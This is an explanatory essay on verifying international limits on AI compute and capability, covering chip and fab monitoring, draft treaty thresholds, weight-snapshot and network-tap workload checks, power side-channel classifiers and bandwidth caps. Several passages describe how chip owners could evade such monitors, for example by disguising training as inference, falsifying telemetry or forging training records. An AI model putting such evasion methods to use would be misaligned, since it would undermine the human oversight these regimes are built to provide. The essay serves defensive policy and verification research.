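# Verifying limits on AI compute and capability by monitoring productive capacity

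## What a limit restricts and what a monitor can watch

Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit artificial intelligence by capping either the computing power used to build a system or the capability of the systems in use. A government that accepts such a cap gives something up, so it will want to know whether its rivals are complying too. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether a party is keeping an agreement. Arms controllers have about a century of practice at verifying limits on warships, missiles and reactors, but the methods for AI are still mostly proposals.

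No binding international limit on AI compute appears to have been in force in late 2026. A France-led declaration on AI safety from November is voluntary (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). The G20 "compact" that Britain hopes for would come up for signature in November 2027 (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

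A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers find good weights by training the model. They run it on huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights slightly at each step to improve its predictions. Training a leading model uses thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months. Factories called fabs make these chips. Running the finished model for users, called inference, mostly uses the same kind of chip.

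### Four things to watch

A limit bans or caps a finished product, called the restricted artefact. A monitor can look for the artefact itself, the activity that produces it, the plant that houses the activity, or the industry that builds and equips the plant. Nuclear weapons are the familiar comparison.

| What a monitor watches | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted artefact | Warhead | Model weights |
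| The activity that produces it | Uranium enrichment | Training run |
| The plant that houses the activity | Centrifuge hall | Data centre |
| The industry that builds the plant | Centrifuge workshop | Fab and lithography supplier |

Enrichment raises the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in rows of centrifuges. To make advanced chips, a fab needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. A party's productive capacity consists of its plants and the industry that supports them.

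The comparison with uranium enrichment is inexact in two ways. First, enrichment produces material that a state must still build into a weapon, whereas a training run produces the restricted model itself. Second, a centrifuge hall plays no part in using a bomb, but the data centre that trained a model can start running it the same day. A monitor of AI therefore has less time between the forbidden activity and its result, but also has two reasons to watch data centres, since they can both train and run models.

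Inspectors need not monitor the same thing that an agreement restricts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between two possible violations, an unauthorised training run and an unauthorised data centre. An agreement could forbid only the training run and still have inspectors count chips, because chips are easier to find than runs.

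### Copies and factories

Monitors have reason to look beyond the artefact because a model is a file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary fast data-centre link of ten gigabits a second can move in under half an hour. Inspectors who watch a state dismantle a warhead know it has one fewer, but they learn almost nothing from watching it delete a model, because they cannot know whether that was the last copy.

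A fab is at the other extreme. Building one takes years, because it needs clean rooms, a very large number of precision machines and a long period of adjustment before most of the chips on a wafer work. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that nobody can at present build a covert fab for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to remain true for some years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, draws the same contrast among the ingredients of AI. It notes that anyone can copy data and algorithms, but compute is physical and can therefore be counted and withheld.

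Finding productive capacity is weaker evidence of a breach than finding a forbidden model, though, because the capacity is dual use, meaning that it can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. A large data centre may only be running a translation service. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and chips that answer customers' questions can also train a prohibited model. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that shutting down all AI chips would remove this difficulty but might do great harm, because some of those chips could be doing valuable or even critical work. They would like chips that run models well and train them badly, but in their view not all current inference chips are bad enough at training.

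### Training compute

Most proposals for limiting AI hardware turn on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a run on identical chips the total is

C = N × P × U × T

where N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second (FLOP/s), U is utilisation, the fraction of that peak which the chips achieve in practice, and T is the length of the run in seconds.

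The usual unit of computing power in this literature is the H100-equivalent, equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Each H100 has a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number formats common for training. A training run on 10,000 of them at 40% utilisation for thirty days, or 2.6 million seconds, uses 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. Wasil and colleagues gave that as the approximate scale of the most powerful systems as of 2024. Such figures date quickly because, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute behind frontier training doubled about every six months over a decade.

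A compute threshold is a quantity of compute above which an agreement bans, licenses or monitors a training run or a group of chips. Drafters can set it as a total, in FLOP, or as a speed, in FLOP/s. A cap on speed restricts N × P, what a group of chips could do each second. A cap on the total restricts the whole product, so a party with few chips could still break it by running them for long enough. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare forbid training above a set total, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

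In the formula, the number of chips and their peak speed describe the plant, while utilisation and duration describe how it is used. Someone who has counted the chips but can't see how they are used can only calculate a ceiling, by assuming full utilisation around the clock. One H100 running at full utilisation for a year performs about 3 × 10²² operations, so a party with about 320 of them could perform at most about 10²⁵ FLOP a year. It would need about 32,000 to reach 10²⁷ in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million.

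A count alone can therefore clear a party only if its entire stock is too small to reach the threshold in the time that matters. Even then, Scher and Thiergart note in discussing which data centres a monitor might safely ignore, clusters that look harmless one by one may be able to do a large run together as techniques for training across several sites improve. For parties with bigger stocks, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) gives two options. Either nobody has the necessary hardware, or those who have it do not use it for the forbidden development. Its draft agreement allows existing AI services to continue, so it must include a way to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training.

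Wasil and colleagues suggest that an outside monitor could use the energy delivered to a data centre to estimate roughly how many operations it performs, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. It is also hard to tell from power use what the operations are for.

### Limits on compute and limits on capability

A limit on training compute restricts which models a laboratory may train, based only on the size of the training run. A limit on deployed capability prohibits putting any model into service if it performs above a measured level, however it was made. The two limits often lead to different results. If a laboratory finds a better algorithm and trains a far stronger model with the compute it already had, it complies with the compute limit but might not be allowed to deploy the model under a capability limit. If it uses an enormous run to train a mediocre model, it violates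 the compute limit but may still deploy the model under the capability limit. A limit on deployed capability also doesn't restrict a laboratory from training a very capable model and keeping it in storage, even if it could deploy the model quickly.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company behind ChatGPT published in November 2026, argues for standards on the capability side, with "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It goes further than a cap on deployment, since it would make progress past each capability threshold conditional on proof of sufficient safeguards. As the measure OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n successive pieces of text that actually came next, then

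perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) )

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among eight options. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

This measure is attractive for use inside one company because it is a single number that changes smoothly, but it is harder to use between governments. The score depends on the test text and on how the software splits that text into pieces, so the parties would have to agree on both. A model that has already seen the test text in training will also look better than it is. A more serious problem is that the tester needs access to the model and some assurance that the tested model is the one in service and that no stronger one exists elsewhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that many properties of frontier models are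 difficult to verify directly, even for the people who built them. A capability limit therefore depends on inspecting the artefact, which is the item in the table that a party can hide most easily.

Hardware is still relevant to a capability limit. One copy of a model can run on a modest number of chips, but serving millions of users or running a large population of AI agents takes many more. A monitor of data centres could therefore bound the scale of a forbidden deployment, though it probably couldn't rule out a small one.

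### Early enough to respond

Wasil and colleagues ask for early and reliable warning, not perfect detection. The warning should come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and monitoring should be very likely to detect a violation. A regime can tolerate missing a run one per cent over the threshold, but not one a hundred times over it. It must also avoid frequent false alarms if the response to an alarm is sanctions or something worse.

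Timing depends on breakout time, the time a party would need, from its decision to break a limit, to obtain what the limit forbids. Verification is useful for stopping a breach when

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

A party that already holds 10,000 H100s could finish the thirty-day run above within weeks of deciding to, and a monthly inspection might come after it ended. The other side would have longer to respond if the party first had to acquire the chips, and longer still if the party had to build the fab. For a party with a secret copy of a forbidden model, breakout time is close to zero. Evidence about capacity can therefore come earlier, which is a second reason to monitor it, besides visibility. But it is also weaker evidence of intent, which may slow the response.

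### The question

Here, capacity monitoring means establishing who holds which chips and data centres, who can make more, and where new chips go. It does not include checking what computation a known set of chips has performed (workload verification) or testing finished models.

The strong claim is that limits on AI compute or capability can be verified only by monitoring hardware capacity, because tests of models and records of training runs cannot give a wary government the assurance it needs. The weaker claim is that capacity monitoring is necessary but not sufficient, because a monitor must also find out what the chips are doing. A third view rejects both claims and holds that checks on models and training runs are enough.

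The arithmetic above gives some reason to doubt the strong claim. Where parties keep large stocks of chips for permitted work, counting the chips gives a ceiling far above any of the proposed thresholds, so a monitor also needs evidence about how the chips are used. The strong claim applies best where an agreement removes most of the chips.

Workload verification, however good, covers only a party's declared stock, which is the chips and facilities it has reported and opened to monitoring. A party may also have hidden capacity, which is anything else it could use to break the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a regime unable to find hidden facilities monitors only the compute that its parties choose to show. Their main principle is that any capacity sufficient for a violation must come under control.

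That principle is an empirical claim about what states need in order to trust an agreement, so past agreements can count against it. One clear case in which states verified a limit well by watching the artefact or the activity, without watching the factories, would be evidence against both the weaker claim and the strong one. How far that case applies to AI would depend on whether the artefact was as easy to copy and hide as a file.

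## The case for monitoring chips, data centres and chip factories

The argument that arms limits must cover factories is about a century old. In 1926 the League of Nations' Preparatory Commission was working on a general disarmament treaty, and its members first had to agree on what counted as an armament. France wanted the treaty to take account of "war potential", meaning the manpower and industry a country could turn to military use, as well as the weapons it already had. France was thinking of Germany. The peace settlement of 1919 had reduced the German army to a small force, but Germany still had more people and more heavy industry than France, and a treaty that counted only soldiers and guns would not have accounted for that advantage.

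Joseph Paul-Boncour, the French delegate, won a vote on the point in May. *Disarmament No Nearer*, a newspaper cable quoting London's Daily Express, says Poland, Belgium, Argentina and Italy sided with him, and claims that Italy did so only because it opposed any control of armaments. In October the New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Report* (1926) carried an unconfirmed story that the Commission's report would endorse the French view over British and American objections. Viscount Cecil, for Britain, had argued that measuring potential would have no practical result, because no procedure of international law could limit a country's economic and industrial resources.

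Cecil's objection is a good argument against limiting industry but a weaker one against monitoring it. A treaty can leave steelworks unrestricted and still require their owners to report what they make. France was arguing more about how to set fair limits than about how to verify them. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930), which came out of the Commission's work, begins with personnel, and its first limit is on the average daily number of troops in each country's land, sea and air forces.

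There is also some doubt about how much France wanted the idea to succeed. In *The French Approach to Disarmament Between 1920-1930*, Chirouf (1988) argues that the military and its expert advisers designed French policy to shield the country's own forces from disarmament, and that war potential was one of three principles they used. A government that doesn't want a treaty can demand terms that no treaty could meet. The French point may still have been right, since a country with idle tank factories can produce tanks sooner than a country with no tank factories. But people who insist on total monitoring should be asked whether they would accept a version that could work.

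### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) made a much fuller argument for controlling plants and materials. Five consultants to the US State Department wrote it, and it is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the official whose committee appointed them, and David Lilienthal, their chairman.

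The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. Much of the process of producing nuclear material is the same for power stations and bombs, so if nations may run the plants and promise only not to build bombs, inspectors have to work out what the operators intend. The consultants cite an estimate that a single gaseous-diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual people as well as accounts and instruments. They doubted that able scientists would take such dreary work. They also expected inspectors to fall behind the operators technically, which would leave them unable to search intelligently for factories that used principles they didn't know about. Worst of all, rival states would suspect one another of cheating, which would give each a motive to cheat.

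The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run the refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors itself. Nations could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. This would make enforcement easier because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". An unauthorised uranium mine would be a violation whatever the ore was for. The consultants wanted danger signals early enough for other nations to act, and they believed that a serious secret programme, from mine to bomb, would be too large to hide. Uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, so monitors could concentrate on it and, as a precaution, thorium.

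They also hoped to "denature" nuclear material, treating it so that it would still fuel a reactor but would not readily make a bomb. Scher and Thiergart would like something similar for AI, chips that run models well but train them badly. The consultants warned that the line between safe and dangerous would move as technology changed, and that the Authority would have to keep redrawing it.

Barnard and colleagues' work on atomic energy only partly supports monitoring data centres while leaving them in national or private hands. They agreed that control must reach productive capacity, but they did not think inspecting it was enough while rival nations operated it. An inspector in a commercial data centre has to tell lawful inference from unlawful training on the same chips, and they expected that sort of judgement to fail. Their reasoning points towards an international operator or a ban on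 large clusters. However, they were judging the inspection methods of 1946, which lacked the cameras, seals and remote sensors that nuclear inspectors use now. Their scheme was never tested, because the Soviet Union blocked the American version of it, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations.

### Three tasks for a monitor of chips

In the AI version of the argument, Koopmanschap and Barten hold that any capacity sufficient for a violation must come under control. They divide the work into three tasks: preventing misuse of chips already under the monitor's control, following newly made chips until they reach a monitored facility, and finding existing chips that are undeclared.

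Tracking new chips can make it easier to find hidden ones. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the monitor needs to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. If some new chips are diverted, the monitor has to keep searching.

Two of the tasks have a crude last resort. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can cut its power. If they can't track new chips, governments can stop production, because there are so few producers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. The search for hidden chips has no such last resort, because inspectors can't shut down a facility they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this search to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls, since smaller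 sites look more like ordinary buildings.

Their analysis covers technical feasibility but not law, commerce or sovereignty. It also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is a large omission for an international agreement. If each government counts its own chips, the other would have to trust the reported number. The analysis covers only specialised AI chips, not gaming cards or ordinary processors.

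Koopmanschap and Barten focus on monitoring productive capacity, but in their view preventing misuse also includes checking what declared chips compute.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts these tasks into treaty language. Its drafters, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, want to stop anyone building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe. They would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they use compute as "an available proxy".

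The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over the code and give supervised access to the data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed when the agreement began. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. The developers of many of these models have published the weights, and the drafters accept that nobody can now stop people using them. They try instead to prevent large modifications to the models, which require hardware.

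Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility open to inspection. The number comes from the training thresholds. In eight-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format in which an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and at 50% utilisation, 16 of them would reach the ban in

T = 10²⁴ / (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds

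or about two years. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. An owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore carry out a run that ought to have had approval, but would find a prohibited one very slow. The rule also covers memory, and it treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place or have links faster than 25 gigabits a second, so an owner can't escape it by dividing a cluster on paper.

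Parties would have 120 days to locate their clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. The list would give each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and parties would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Large data centres could stay in place under their current owners, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

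Monitors would track new chips from the manufacture of memory and logic chips through to installation. Any factory they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Under the draft, chip sales between parties would be approved by default, but sales of chip-making equipment would need consensus in an executive council that would at first consist of the United States and China. The drafters are stricter about equipment because AI chips last only a few years, while a country that built a chip industry and then left the agreement could supply itself for much longer. The council could also cap annual chip production to keep any party from building up the means for a quick breakout.

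Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips need monitoring as well as new ones, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if growing production soon makes today's stock a small share of the total. They also argue that voluntary declarations wouldn't be enough, because the US and Chinese governments would each assume that the other was hiding some chips. And with present technology, inspectors can't check how someone is using a chip without knowing where it is. This last point matters most, because a rival needs some reason to believe that the list of declared chips is complete.

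The draft relies on much more than hardware, though. Inspectors check what the chips are doing and have them powered off if they can't tell. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because they would reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. It enforces this restriction through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

Scher and colleagues also concede that keeping the chips shortens breakout time. If the parties dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI services. Doing so gives up much of the early warning that makes capacity attractive to monitor, since the first sign of a forbidden run could be a change in how chips that were already counted are being used.

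### Where to set the threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with three other proposals from 2025 that set thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column below shows how long the largest cluster that would escape licensing or monitoring would take to reach the banned amount of compute, assuming it runs at its rated speed throughout.

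| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters licensed or monitored above | Time for the largest exempt cluster to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s | 2 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not set | Not set | No limit on speed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | About 320 years |
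| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | About 32 years |

Of the three proposals that set a cluster threshold, Scher and colleagues' is the lowest, so the clusters it exempts are the smallest. But their ban starts at such a low level of compute that an exempt cluster would still reach it sooner than under the other two proposals. Twenty-four exempt clusters working together could reach it in a month. The draft forbids owners from networking clusters in this way, but inspectors would not be on site to see it.

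Miotti and colleagues also ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, even with a licence. A cluster running at that speed would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's equivalent limit is 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which cuts the time to under four months. A monitor enforcing the lower limit could learn a good deal from the number of chips in a building, but one enforcing Aguirre's would depend more on knowing what the chips were doing.

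A lower limit on training compute covers more models but is harder to verify. At 40% utilisation, a thirty-day run needs about 1,000 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 10,000 to reach 10²⁵ and a million to reach 10²⁷. Ruling out a secret site with a million chips is far easier than ruling out one with a thousand. The 10²⁴ limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and because better algorithms will make models trained at the limit more capable over time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that predates the draft limit, used about three times that much compute.

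The proposals contain surprisingly little about hidden chips, given how much depends on them. Neither Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal nor Aguirre's includes a measure for finding undeclared facilities, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's tables of policies.

### The premises and their tests

Advocates of monitoring capacity argue that only this approach can give a government timely warning, because models are easy to copy and hard to detect, while the hardware used to make them is large, slow to build and available from only a few suppliers. Their conclusion also depends on three premises that they do not always state: that making a forbidden model requires this hardware, that no other evidence is good enough, and that governments will respond to a warning.

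| Premise | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|
| Inspectors cannot verify a limit by looking for the artefact | Treaties that counted warships and missiles |
| Monitors can find and count the capacity | Inspection of German factories after 1918; dual-use nuclear, chemical and biological plants; methods for tracking new chips and finding hidden ones |
| A forbidden model requires that capacity | The rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability |
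| No other evidence gives enough assurance | Methods for checking what declared chips have computed |
| Governments will accept the monitoring and act on a warning | German rearmament; the later limits on West Germany, Japan and Iraq; states' present attitudes to inspection |

The treaties on warships and missiles are the most direct historical test of monitoring productive capacity, though a battleship is far harder to hide than an AI model. Biological weapons are a useful contrast, because a small laboratory can make them and the capacity to do so is no easier to find than the weapons. If algorithms improve enough, AI could become similar, and a monitor would learn much less from counting large data centres.

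Whether monitoring productive capacity is the only way to verify limits on AI depends on what workload verification can achieve. Koopmanschap and Barten, like Scher and colleagues, combine chip counts with checks on what the chips compute. Their work therefore supports the claim that capacity monitoring is necessary much better than the claim that it is enough.

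## The case for verifying what declared chips are used for

A limit on AI training forbids an activity, so some researchers argue that monitors should examine how chips are used instead of counting them. Much of their work builds on a scheme for detecting large forbidden training runs, set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit points out that training a model for public benefit and training one for crime require the same chips, and differ at most in their code and data. An inspector could therefore count every chip in a data centre without learning whether its owner had kept to the limit.

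Governments that can't tell lawful from unlawful work tend to restrict both. Shavit's example is the American export controls of October 2022, which denied China the fastest chips partly because some might go into weapons. He argues that the two governments might not need such a ban if they could agree on permitted uses and check them. A treaty involves the same trade-off. David (in Somerville) (2026) says in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools for checking workloads aren't ready. Better tools would let owners turn them back on. He says he is no expert and relied heavily on AI for his research, but under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would also have chips powered off when they can't tell what the chips are doing.

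Examining what chips are used for also allows for more precise rules, which a chip count can't help enforce. Shavit's scheme could enforce limits on what data a developer uses, how much of the training is reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or how well the finished model scores on a test.

### Snapshots of the weights

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights among many chips. During training, each chip holds an up-to-date piece of the weights, which Shavit uses as a fingerprint of the training run.

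1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the piece of the model in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the software records a hash of it, which is a short code that in practice only that exact copy will produce. The timing is random so that the owner can't swap in harmless weights beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the settings, the data in order, and the full weights at regular intervals.
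3. Inspectors pick some of the owner's chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the stored copy and a training record that leads to it.
5. Inspectors choose a few stretches of that record. For each stretch they start from one set of saved weights, repeat the training, and see whether they arrive at the next set.
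6. If the record holds up, they compare it with the rules.

Small hardware errors mean that repeating a stretch of training never gives exactly the same weights, so the inspectors accept a result that is close enough. They repeat the training on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to outside networks. The developer at first hands over only hashes of the record, and later loads the record itself into the cluster. If this works, inspectors learn whether the run complied but never see the model or the data.

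They need to catch only one chip from a forbidden run. Suppose that the run occupies a share q of an owner's chips for T days, that each chip takes f snapshots a day on average, and that inspectors take one sample of chips in that time. To catch the run with probability p, they must sample at least

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

chips, where 1 − e^(−fT) is the chance that a chip in the run took at least one snapshot. An owner of 100,000 H100s would need about 3,900 of them, or 3.9%, to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days at full speed. With one snapshot every ten days, inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching the run if they sampled 62 chips a month. Strictly, this guarantee covers runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before the threshold doesn't incriminate anyone.

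Enforcing a lower compute limit takes far more inspectors. If the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips were all H100s, inspectors would have to sample about 150,000 a year to enforce a worldwide limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 1.5 million to enforce the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Shavit assumes that one person can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the higher limit would require roughly 150 inspectors and the lower one 1,500. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

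The scheme is still a design, and its hardest part is preventing a developer from inventing a false training record that leads to the true weights. Shavit left this as an open problem, and other researchers had already defeated the method he started from. The chips also need built-in software that their owners can't replace, and many chips already sold have no such protection. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper mainly by researchers at the American think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues report that Nvidia, Huawei and other designers have introduced or announced relevant security features. The researchers expect current versions to be hackable. Some owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, which has no model weights to copy. Shavit would exempt some chips for this reason, and his guarantee would then cover only the chips that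 an owner lets inspectors monitor.

### Re-running logged work

Other designs move the monitoring off the chip so they can work with hardware already in use. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes using network taps, simple devices that copy the traffic between servers. A tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the other government, while the data centre's owner keeps the traffic. If the owner later alters this record, it will no longer match the hashes. The other government then picks a past period at random, and the owner must load the traffic from that period into a sealed set of computers. These repeat the work and release only an answer in an agreed form, such as that the data centre was running a model from an approved list.

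The proposed verification covers inference as well as training. Under the draft proposal, the equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1%, and be ready within weeks or months of a decision. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because several devices of different origin would do the same calculation and inspectors would compare the results. Both sides would still have to trust the site's physical security, including guards, cameras and regular wiring checks. They would also need a procedure for handling mismatches, since a stray memory error can look the same as an attempt to cheat.

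Repeating a logged job shows that the log is accurate, but not that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues therefore also propose what they call compute accounting, in which inspectors total the operations in all the declared work and compare that with an estimate, based on sensors such as power meters, of how much the chips actually did. Errors in the estimate can hide undeclared work, so the method suits high thresholds much better than low ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform at most about 3 × 10²⁶ operations a year, and an error of 5% of that maximum is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, sixteen times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban.

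Engineers had begun to build parts of such a system by mid-2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment on racks of H100s and publishes its findings, including failures. These are the developers' own accounts, and both projects are far smaller than a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

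### Reading the power supply

It may be possible to recognise training without seeing any data. In each step of training, a chip runs the model on some data, works backwards to find how the weights should change, and then updates them. Inference involves only the first of these. The update is limited by the speed of the chip's memory, and it leaves a distinctive dip in the current the chip draws.

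Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. For the fourth, the detection rate had a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 88%. An extra rule raised the rate to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule after seeing how the disguise worked, and an evader could respond with a new disguise.

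Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used chips' own readings of their power use, temperature and so on to detect training. Their data included 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. They reached about 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but only 43% on the hardest disguise. Their method needs no extra equipment, but the readings pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so the owner could falsify them.

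Classifiers like these have to learn from examples of cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids this by fitting a detector to recordings of the declared work and flagging anything else. With 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference during a day of testing, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the detector depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the owner trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the detector can miss later training without any sign that it has failed. Kimpson also used a very small model, with 168 million weights, and did not test the detector against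 an owner who adapts to it.

One false alarm is not enough to establish a rate, but if every chip behaved like Kimpson's, a data centre with 10,000 of them would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Monitors could ignore isolated alarms, because a big training run should trigger alarms on many chips at once, but they would then miss small runs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) instead models the power draw of a whole building, with one main job running over a background of smaller ones. Its detector looks for the regular pattern that training produces in the power draw. The data come from this mathematical model rather than from measurements at a working data centre.

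Power readings can show what kind of work a chip is doing, but not which model it is working on or whether that model is dangerous, so in principle they reveal little to an inspector. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used similar signals to recover a model's design and even its weights, so a chip owner might reasonably object to a rival's probe.

The difference between training and inference may also shrink. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers increasingly improve results by using more computation when a model answers, and that if training and inference come to look alike, it will be harder to separate them with classifiers. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, since the model has to generate many answers to learn from.

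### Limits on bandwidth

Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging their changes to the weights. MIRI's *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's informal account of Scher and Thiergart's report, therefore suggests limiting training by capping the speed of the links between chips. If two groups of chips training a trillion-weight model exchange a two-byte change for every weight after each step, each exchange moves as much data as a copy of the whole model. Over a ten-gigabit link, communication alone would take five years for a run of 100,000 steps. A user's question and the model's answer come to a few thousand bytes of text, so inference for the public could continue.

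A cap on traffic between groups of chips is the least intrusive of the methods, because inspectors would have to check the cables and the rate of traffic but not the content. It gives fairly good evidence that separate groups are not training one model together, as long as developers can't greatly reduce the traffic this requires. But developers are trying to reduce it so that they can train across several sites, and MIRI lists progress in distributed training among the main challenges for verification. The cap also doesn't limit a run that fits inside one group, so each group must be too small to reach the threshold alone, and inspectors still have to count its chips. MIRI describes the idea without reporting a trial. Shavit considered restricting the links only for chips exempt from his scheme, and he left open how inspectors would confirm afterwards how an owner had connected them.

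### Evaluators inside the laboratory

A limit on capability needs evidence about the model itself. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an ideal agreement might allow dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They use compute thresholds instead because AI safety is still too poorly understood.

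In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories. Of the current proposals, this comes closest to inspecting the restricted artefact. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the evaluators would have the same access as employees while a model was in development, and could test whether it had crossed agreed danger thresholds. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind services offered to the public, but Chinese rules do not place outside evaluators in laboratories on a continuing basis.

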